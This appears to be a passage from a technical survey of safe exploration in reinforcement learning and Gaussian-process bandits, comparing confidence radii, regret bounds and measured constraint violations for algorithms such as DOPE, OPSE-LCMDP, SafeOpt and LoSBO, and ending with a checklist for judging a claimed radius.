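All these bounds omit logarithmic factors and hold with high probability. The OptCMDP entry uses Yu and colleagues' conversion. Liu and colleagues show that their first algorithm can also work without the safe policy's exact cost.

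The best lower bound that Yu and colleagues cite is of order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$, for problems without a cost limit. The DOPE+ bound is larger by a factor of $H\sqrt S/(\tau-c_0)$. If the safety gap $\tau-c_0$ is a fixed fraction of $H$, only the $\sqrt S$ remains. None of these papers proves that a small gap must increase the $\sqrt K$ term, and this question also remains open for bandits.

### Simulations with finite states

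Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptCMDP and OptPess-LP on two problems, averaging over 20 runs. In one, the three states form a circle. In the other, a wireless base station must keep a media buffer from running empty while using its fast service at most half the time on average. OptPess-LP and DOPE never exceeded the limit on expected cost, while OptCMDP exceeded it substantially. OptPess-LP's regret grew linearly for a long time because it kept playing the safe policy. DOPE moved on from the safe policy much earlier.

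Yu and colleagues ran DOPE and DOPE+ for 200,000 episodes of 30 steps on a three-state problem, with five runs each. DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm broke the limit. But the penalty in the DOPE+ theorem would have been more than 100,000 per step even at the end, so the algorithm could only have used the safe policy. The simulated algorithm must have used a smaller penalty, which the safety theorem doesn't cover.

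### Linear models and the cover of value functions

Counting fails when there are too many states to visit each one repeatedly. Linear models avoid this by giving every state-action pair a known vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features. The mean reward, the mean cost and the transition probabilities are all linear in these features. For any function $V$ of the next state, the expected value is then also linear:

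$$\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')=\langle\phi(s,a),w\rangle,$$

where the vector $w$ depends on $V$. The learner can estimate $w$ by regularised least squares, with $V(s')$ at the observed next states as the data. It never has to estimate the transition probabilities themselves.

If $V$ is fixed in advance and takes values between 0 and $H$, the noise has mean zero and scale at most $H/2$. The ellipsoid from the section on linear models then applies, with a squared radius of order $dH^2$ up to logarithms. But the learner doesn't know the true value function. It works backwards from the last step and uses an estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$, calculated from the same earlier episodes that supplied the next states in the regression. The estimate may be high at certain states because of the same random draws that led there, so the noise no longer has mean zero given $\hat V_{h+1}$.

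The standard solution is to prove the bound for every function that the algorithm might produce. There are infinitely many, so the proof uses a cover. A typical estimated value function depends on a vector of $d$ regression coefficients and a $d\times d$ matrix that determines the exploration bonus, so the logarithm of the covering number grows like $d^2$. The cover therefore makes the squared radius grow like $d^2H^2$ instead of $dH^2$.

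This accounts for the $d^{3/2}$ in many regret bounds. The radius contributes $dH$, the sum of uncertainties over $K$ episodes contributes $\sqrt{dK}$ per step, and there are $H$ steps, so the product is $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$. Count-based intervals bound the error in the transition probabilities, so they hold for every value function at once and need no cover.

A cost limit makes the cover harder to build. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 and future costs of 0 and 1. A greedy policy takes the second action, so its future cost is 1. If the first estimate rises by 0.002, the policy switches to the first action and the future cost falls to 0. Nearly identical reward estimates can therefore lead to very different cost functions, so a fine cover of the reward estimates doesn't necessarily give a fine cover of the cost functions. A softmax policy avoids this jump because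 the probability of each action changes smoothly with its estimated value.

### Limits at every step

A limit can apply to every step instead of the whole episode, so that each action must satisfy $c_h(s,a)\le\tau$. This is closer to the bandit problem because whether an action is safe in a given state depends only on its mean cost there. The cost ellipsoid therefore needs no cover of value functions, and transition error affects only the estimated reward.

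*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) studies this kind of limit in linear models and relies on a known safe action in each state. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) also allows some states to be unsafe. Transitions then matter for safety again, because an action within the limit can still lead to an unsafe state.

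A limit at every step can be stricter than the application requires. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2025) gives the example of a drone that may use a lot of energy for a short time but must not drain its battery.

### Limits on whole episodes in linear models

Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm OPSE-LCMDP keeps the expected total within a single limit in every episode, with high probability. They describe it as the first algorithm for linear models to do this with practical computation and regret of order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. An earlier algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues allows total violations of order $\sqrt K$. Its computation grows like $K^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, and $K^H$ is $10^{30}$ for 1,000 episodes of ten steps.

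The safe policy is harder to use in a constrained Markov decision process than in a linear bandit. In a linear bandit, the safe action is a single feature vector, so the learner can build its known cost into the estimate. A policy in a Markov decision process may be a nonlinear function of the state, so this method doesn't carry over directly. Kitamura and colleagues instead play the safe policy whenever the uncertainty about its cost exceeds half the safety gap. Each such episode reduces the uncertainty, so there can't be many of them.

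They first prove this for a linear bandit, where the number of such rounds grows only logarithmically with $K$. For example, suppose the safe policy always plays the same action of length 1, and the problem has five features, a noise scale of 0.5, a safety gap of 0.3, a million rounds, $\delta=0.05$ and parameter vectors of length at most 1. The rule then requires about 1,480 plays of the safe action.

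In the full problem, the algorithm uses a softmax policy with one adjustable parameter that balances optimism about reward against pessimism about cost. It finds a suitable value by repeatedly halving the search interval. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states.

The regret bound is of order

$$\frac{1}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{d^5H^8K},$$

plus a term of order $1/(\tau-c_0)^2$ that doesn't grow like $\sqrt K$. For a limit at every step, Kitamura and colleagues cite a bound by Roknilamouki and colleagues that is smaller by a factor of $dH^2$. This factor is 1,000 with ten features and ten steps. If the safety gap is 1, the bound for whole episodes becomes smaller than the largest possible regret only after about $10^{11}$ episodes, even without its constants and logarithms. Kitamura and colleagues state that it remains open whether the factor $1/(\tau-c_0)$ in front of $\sqrt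 K$ is necessary.

### General classes of transition functions

For nonlinear models, the learner can start with a known class of transition functions and keep those that fit the data. Osband and Van Roy's *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* builds such sets around a least-squares fit to the observed next states, with the squared radius derived earlier for general classes. Its regret bound is for problems without a cost limit and depends on the eluder dimension of the class and on how strongly future reward changes with the mean next state.

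The same quantities give a cost penalty. Suppose the expected future cost changes by at most $\Lambda$ for each unit of change in the mean next state. If the estimated mean next state is wrong by at most $w$ at some step, that error adds at most $\Lambda w$ to the expected cost.

For example, if there are 1,000 candidate transition functions that do not change between steps, the noise has scale 0.1 in every direction, and $\delta=0.05$, then the squared radius is $8\times0.01\times\log(20{,}000)\approx0.79$. After 100 visits to a state-action pair, $w$ is at most $\sqrt{0.79/100}\approx0.089$ for that pair. With $\Lambda=2$, the penalty is about 0.18 per step, regardless of the number of states.

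Adding this penalty to the cost keeps every policy in the cautious set safe, by the same argument as for finite states. To bound regret, a proof would also have to show that the learner soon has more than the safe policy to choose from, that its reward bonus makes up for the policies it must avoid, and that the penalties along its own path add up to order $\sqrt K$. None of the papers discussed here proves all three for a general class, so they establish $\sqrt K$ regret without violations only for the finite and linear models above.

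## Kernel models and radii set by hand

Sometimes a learner can assume only that similar actions have similar costs, without a list of candidate cost functions or features in which costs are linear. A confidence set can then be built from a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ chosen in advance that measures how similar two actions are. For example, the squared exponential kernel is $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is the length scale. It equals 0.61 for actions one length scale apart and 0.01 for actions three length scales apart.

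A kernel also defines a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of actions are jointly normal with covariance $k$. Conditioning it on $t$ noisy observations $y$ gives a mean and a standard deviation at every action:

$$\mu_t(x)=k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad s_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

The matrix $K_t$ contains the similarities among the actions played, and the vector $k_t(x)$ their similarities to $x$. The mean is the regularised least-squares fit at the centre of the linear ellipsoid, with possibly infinitely many features. The confidence interval at $x$ is

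$$\mu_t(x)\pm b_t\,s_t(x).$$

The multiplier $b_t$ corresponds to a squared radius of $\lambda b_t^2$, which includes the regularisation term. In some papers $\beta_t$ means $b_t$ and in others it means $b_t^2$, so the same multiplier can appear as $\beta_t = 2$ in one paper and $\beta_t = 4$ in another.

### Function norm and information gain

These formulas can also be used when the true cost function $f$ is fixed rather than random. The guarantee then depends on the norm $\|f\|$ in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space), which plays the same role as the length of the parameter vector in a linear model. The norm is large if the function changes a lot between actions that the kernel treats as similar. With the squared exponential kernel, a function that is 0 at one action and 1 at another has a norm of at least 1.26 if the actions are one length scale apart, and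 at least 10 if they are a tenth of a length scale apart.

The information gain measures how much $t$ observations can reveal about the function at best:

$$\gamma_t=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_t}\tfrac12\log\det(I+K_t/\lambda).$$

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the learner chooses among ten actions for 100 rounds. The information gain is at most $5\log 11\approx12.0$ if the kernel treats the actions as unrelated, and about 2.3 if it treats them as identical.

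Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, bound the growth of the maximum information gain over $T$ rounds for common kernels with $d$-dimensional actions. The bound is of order $d\log T$ for linear functions and $(\log T)^{d+1}$ for the squared exponential kernel. For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions when its parameter $\nu$ is small, it is of order $T^{d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}\log T$. With $\nu=2.5$, the power of $T$ is 0.29 in one dimension and 0.55 in two.

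### The proved radii

Let $B$ be a known upper bound on $\|f\|$. For noise that never exceeds $\sigma$ in size, with $\lambda=\sigma^2$, Srinivas and colleagues prove a confidence set with

$$b_t^2=2B^2+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta).$$

(Their $B$ bounds the squared norm, so it appears there without the square.) Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, allow any sub-Gaussian noise with scale $R$ and prove

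$$b_t=B+R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\log(1/\delta)\big)},\qquad\lambda=1+2/T.$$

As in the linear radius, one term ($B$) covers the bias from regularisation and the other covers the noise. Only $\gamma_{t-1}$ grows with the number of rounds. The proof uses the mixture method, averaging over random functions from the Gaussian process instead of random vectors. The resulting bound holds for all actions and rounds on a single event. The theorem is stated for every $t\ge1$, but the 1 under the square root compensates for the $2/T$ in $\lambda$ only up to about round $T$.

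A learner can replace the worst-case $\gamma_t$ with the determinant for the actions it actually played:

$$b_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\log\det(I+K_t/\lambda)+2\log(1/\delta)}.$$

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) recommends this version and traces it to Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. The paper's printed formula is missing a square root on the determinant, which makes the set larger than necessary but still valid.

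The table compares these rules after 100 rounds with ten unrelated actions, $\lambda\approx1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so the norm is at most $\sqrt{10}$, and the noise lies between $-1$ and 1.

| Rule | Multiplier $b$ | Squared radius |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | 1,257 | 1.6 million |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 8.8 | 78 |
| Determinant, all actions played equally | 8.6 | 75 |
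| Determinant, one action played throughout | 6.4 | 41 |
| Set by hand | 2 | 4 |

With a multiplier of 1,257, the learner would need to play an action about 1.6 million times to get the half-width of its confidence interval below 1. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls this bound "quite loose".

The later radius can also be too large to give a useful regret bound. The bound is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, apart from a smaller term. With the Matérn bound on $\gamma_T$ above, $\nu=2.5$ and two dimensions, it grows like $T^{1.05}$, although regret can grow no faster than $T$. Srinivas and colleagues claim regret that grows more slowly than $T$ in any dimension, but for this kernel their formulas support that only when the function is random. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) improves the analysis for fixed functions.

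### How SafeOpt certifies new actions

The best-known safe algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015). One function is both objective and constraint. The learner looks for the highest value and must never play an action whose value is below a threshold. If we define cost as minus the value, the threshold becomes a cost limit $\tau$.

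The algorithm needs a starting set of safe actions and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most the cost can change per unit of distance between actions. In each round it does the following:

1. It intersects each action's new interval with the earlier ones, so that intervals never widen.
2. It certifies an action $x'$ if some certified action $x$ has an upper cost bound $u_t(x)$ with $u_t(x)+L\,\|x-x'\|\le\tau$.
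3. Among the certified actions, it finds those that could still be the best and those whose measurement could lead to new certifications.
4. It plays whichever of these has the widest interval.

Suppose the limit is 0.5, $L=2$, and a dose of 0.20 has an upper cost bound of 0.30. The learner can certify doses up to 0.30. If further plays lower the upper cost bound at dose 0.30 to 0.36, it can certify doses up to 0.37. It never crosses a region where the cost is above the limit, so it cannot reach a better dose beyond that region. Sui and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best action it can reach by such steps.

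They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action played is safe and the learner eventually finds an action close to the best reachable one. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, valid values of $B$ and $L$, and bounded noise with mean zero given the past. It uses the radius of Srinivas and colleagues, with a proportionally long waiting time. In the ten-action example, if all ten are reachable, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of 0.1 only after about $7\times10^{15}$ rounds.

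The paper also incorrectly describes $B$ as a bound on the norm. The lemma requires a bound on the squared norm, so for a function with norm 10, $B$ should be 100.

Sui and colleagues mention a practical variant that uses no Lipschitz constant and certifies an action as safe when the action's own confidence interval is within the limit. This variant became popular in robotics, and its safety depends entirely on the confidence intervals.

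### Why people set the multiplier to 2 or 3

A learner that uses a radius $b$ with a proved guarantee may never leave its starting point. Fiedler and colleagues report implementations that instead fix $b$ at 2, 3 or 4, and they know of none before their own that used a proved value. Even Srinivas and colleagues divided their theoretical $b^2$ by 5 in experiments, because cross-validation showed that the smaller value worked better.

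A multiplier of 2 gives a 95% interval for a single action in a single round, if the cost function is a draw from the assumed Gaussian process. To cover ten actions in every round at the same confidence level, another theorem of Srinivas and colleagues gives a multiplier of about 5.5 at round 100 under the same assumption. No norm bound is needed. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) takes this approach for both reward and constraint. The probability is an average over functions drawn from the Gaussian process, so it doesn't bound the risk for a particular patient or machine.

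The two kinds of assumption are also incompatible on a continuous range of actions, because a function drawn from a Gaussian process has infinite norm there with probability 1. On a finite grid, the expected squared norm of a draw equals the number of grid points. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on such draws over a 50 by 50 grid, so a typical norm was about 50 and would have been larger on a finer grid.

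For a fixed function, a constant multiplier has no proven bound on its failure probability. With a multiplier of 2 and $k(x,x)=1$, the interval far from any data is always $0\pm2$, although a function with norm 10 can take values up to 10.

### Measured violations

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals alone. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy points for each. With $b=2$, the function left the interval at one or more points in an average of 27% of data sets, and this rate varied greatly between functions. The data came from $[0,1]$, but they checked the intervals on $[-2,2]$, so some of the misses may have been in regions without data.

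They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10, with 20 rounds per run. Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for SafeOpt with the determinant radius, used $\delta=0.01$ and a norm bound $B$ of 2.5, 10 or 20. LoSBO, their second remedy, doesn't use the radius for safety. They measured performance as the final value's margin above the threshold, divided by the largest possible margin.

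| | $b=2$ | $B=2.5$ | $B=10$ | $B=20$ | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Unsafe runs, all functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

The paper reports the 28.6% as the result for one generated function, which its table shows was the worst of the 100. Still, a safety guarantee has to hold for each function, and a user can't know beforehand whether theirs is a bad one. With $B=2.5$, the worst function is far above the permitted 1% even though the average is below it.

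The norm bound $B$ matters so much here because the noise was small. The settings given for the comparison are noise between $-0.01$ and 0.01 and $\lambda=0.01$. With these, the multiplier is $B$ plus a noise term of at most about 1.4 over 20 rounds.

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) certifies an action $x'$ from a single observed cost $y$ at $x$ if

$$y+E+L\,\|x-x'\|\le\tau,$$

where $E$ bounds the size of the noise. If both bounds are right, every action is safe with certainty, whatever the multiplier, which becomes an ordinary tuning parameter for exploration. LoS-GP-UCB applies the same rule to problems with more dimensions, where SafeOpt's grid of actions would be too large.

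In the experiments, LoSBO received a Lipschitz constant calculated from the true function with a 10% margin, but in practice the user would have to supply one. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can judge a maximum rate of change much better than a function norm. There is no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that in some cases it does not.

### When the norm bound is too small

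Data can show that a norm bound $B$ is too small. If the noise never exceeds $E$, the learner can calculate the smallest norm of any function that passes within $E$ of every observation. If that norm exceeds $B$, the bound is wrong. For example, noiseless costs of 0 and 1 at two points a tenth of a length scale apart rule out a bound of 2.5.

Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing a bound and doubling it when necessary. This works for regret because a bad start adds only a limited loss, but a safe learner may break the limit before the data show that the first guess was too small. Choosing a very large bound doesn't solve the problem, because it can prevent the learner from starting. Raising the bound from the correct value of 10 to 20 increased the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%. If the bound fails during a run, the learner can return to the known safe action, but it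 can't undo earlier violations.

### When the noise scale is wrong

Setting the multiplier by hand, here to 2, also assumes that $\lambda$ matches the real noise variance, because the proved multiplier includes $R/\sqrt\lambda$. If the noise scale is twice the assumed one, the noise part of the multiplier has to double. In the ten-action example, that part of Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier rises from 5.6 to 11.3.

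Repeating the safe action reveals an underestimate of $R$. Fifty repetitions give the standard deviation to within about 10% if the noise is roughly normal, but they have a 61% chance of missing a shock that occurs once in 100 plays. If the observations have a known physical range, a value of $R$ derived from that range is more reliable. Otherwise the learner needs a bound designed for unknown variance, such as the one in *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization*. LoSBO is more demanding because it needs a finite bound $E$ on the noise, which normal noise does not have.

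### When the true function is outside the class

Suppose the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at some setting because a motor stalls. No function with a finite norm under the usual smooth kernels has such a jump. Under the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale $\ell$, two exact observations on either side of the jump, a distance $h$ apart, imply a norm of at least about $\ell/h$, so halving the distance doubles this lower bound. The bound grows without limit as the observations get denser, which shows that the function is outside the class.

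A safe learner is unlikely to see this warning because it collects data only on the safe side of the jump, where the function may look smooth. A rougher kernel helps with functions that bend sharply, but not with a jump. LoSBO also fails, because a function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant. If the user knows that some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the learner can use a larger radius and a lower limit, as for finite classes. Otherwise, safety has to come from outside the model, for example from a physical cut-off.

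### When the learner refits the kernel

Many programs re-estimate the length scale as data arrive, but the proofs require a kernel fixed in advance, because the function space, the norm and the information gain all depend on it. Early data come from near the safe starting point. If the cost is flat there, the fitted length scale may be too long, which makes the intervals too narrow where the cost begins to rise. A fitted length scale that keeps shrinking as the safe region grows is a warning sign of this problem.

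Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong but fixed length scale. When the length scale was four times too long, they report unsafe behaviour in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. These numbers can't both be right, because the average rate across functions can't exceed the worst function's rate. The test used Matérn kernels, for which changing the length scale changes the norms of the functions in the class but not which functions belong to it. With $\nu=1.5$, a length scale four times too long can make a function's norm up to eight times larger, so the failures are another case of a norm bound that is too small.

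When the length scale is uncertain, a learner can fix a list of kernels before the run, each with its own norm bound, and certify an action only if it is safe under every kernel. Only one kernel on the list needs to be correct. Because that kernel doesn't depend on the data, the failure probability doesn't need to be divided among the kernels. In LoSBO, refitting the kernel cannot affect safety.

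### Estimating the norm from data

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that typical engineering knowledge doesn't yield a norm bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates such a bound within a safe learning algorithm, with statistical guarantees for the estimate and a proof of safety. The paper tests the algorithm on simulators and a real inverted pendulum. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists this method among those that treat the unknown function as random.

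Wenzel and colleagues keep the function fixed but assume that observations are exact and that the whole domain can be sampled safely. They fit the smoothest function through the data, and its norm never exceeds that of the true function. As the observations get denser, this norm rises towards the true value at a rate that depends on how smooth the true function is. Their first method extrapolates the rise to estimate the true norm, and their second adds up the estimated remaining increases to get an upper bound on it.

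For $\sin(2\pi x)$ and one Matérn kernel, the true norm is 21.192, and the two methods give 21.190 and 21.288. The paper states that the second method always gave an upper bound when the true norm was known, but its table includes an estimate of 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880. The error is tiny, but it shows that the estimate is not a certified upper bound.

No method can certify a norm bound from finite data alone. If a function fits the data, adding a narrow bump between two neighbouring observations leaves the fit unchanged, but a tall enough bump makes the norm as large as we like. Wenzel and colleagues used up to 513 points on an interval of length 2 in their one-dimensional tests, and a bump narrower than 0.004 can still fit between neighbouring points. They rule out such cases by assuming extra smoothness and a sampling grid fine enough to show the final rate of convergence, and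 they acknowledge that the second assumption is partly heuristic.

This setting suits an engineer who wants to replace a slow controller with a fast approximation and can safely query the original offline. A safe learner, by contrast, has only noisy data from a small region, so the unknown function could have a bump anywhere the learner has not yet been allowed to sample.

### Checking a claimed radius

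1. **What does the number multiply?** Find out whether it is squared, and which $\lambda$ goes with it.
2. **Which constants did the user assume, and on what grounds?** Look for the norm bound, noise scale, kernel, length scale and any Lipschitz constant. A sensor's range can justify a noise scale. Good results on another problem can't justify a norm bound.
3. **Which constants did someone tune?** If the multiplier came from trial and error, the violations during those trials count too.
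4. **Does one event cover all actions and rounds?** Check the proof as well as the wording, and whether the guarantee ends at a horizon.
5. **Did the program use the proved formula?** A theorem doesn't cover an experiment that scales its radius down.
6. **How often did the learner fail to start?** A method that never leaves the safe action has no violations.
7. **Are violations reported for the worst function?** Even zero violations in 10,000 independent runs leave room for a true rate of about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

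| Rule | Assumed | Tuned | Covers all rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | Norm, noise bound, kernel | Nothing | Yes |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | Norm, noise scale, kernel | Nothing | Up to about round $T$ |
| Determinant | Norm, noise scale, kernel | Nothing | Yes |
| Multiplier of 2 or 3 | Noise variance, kernel | Multiplier | No |
| LoSBO | Lipschitz constant, noise bound | Multiplier, with no effect on safety | Yes, with certainty |
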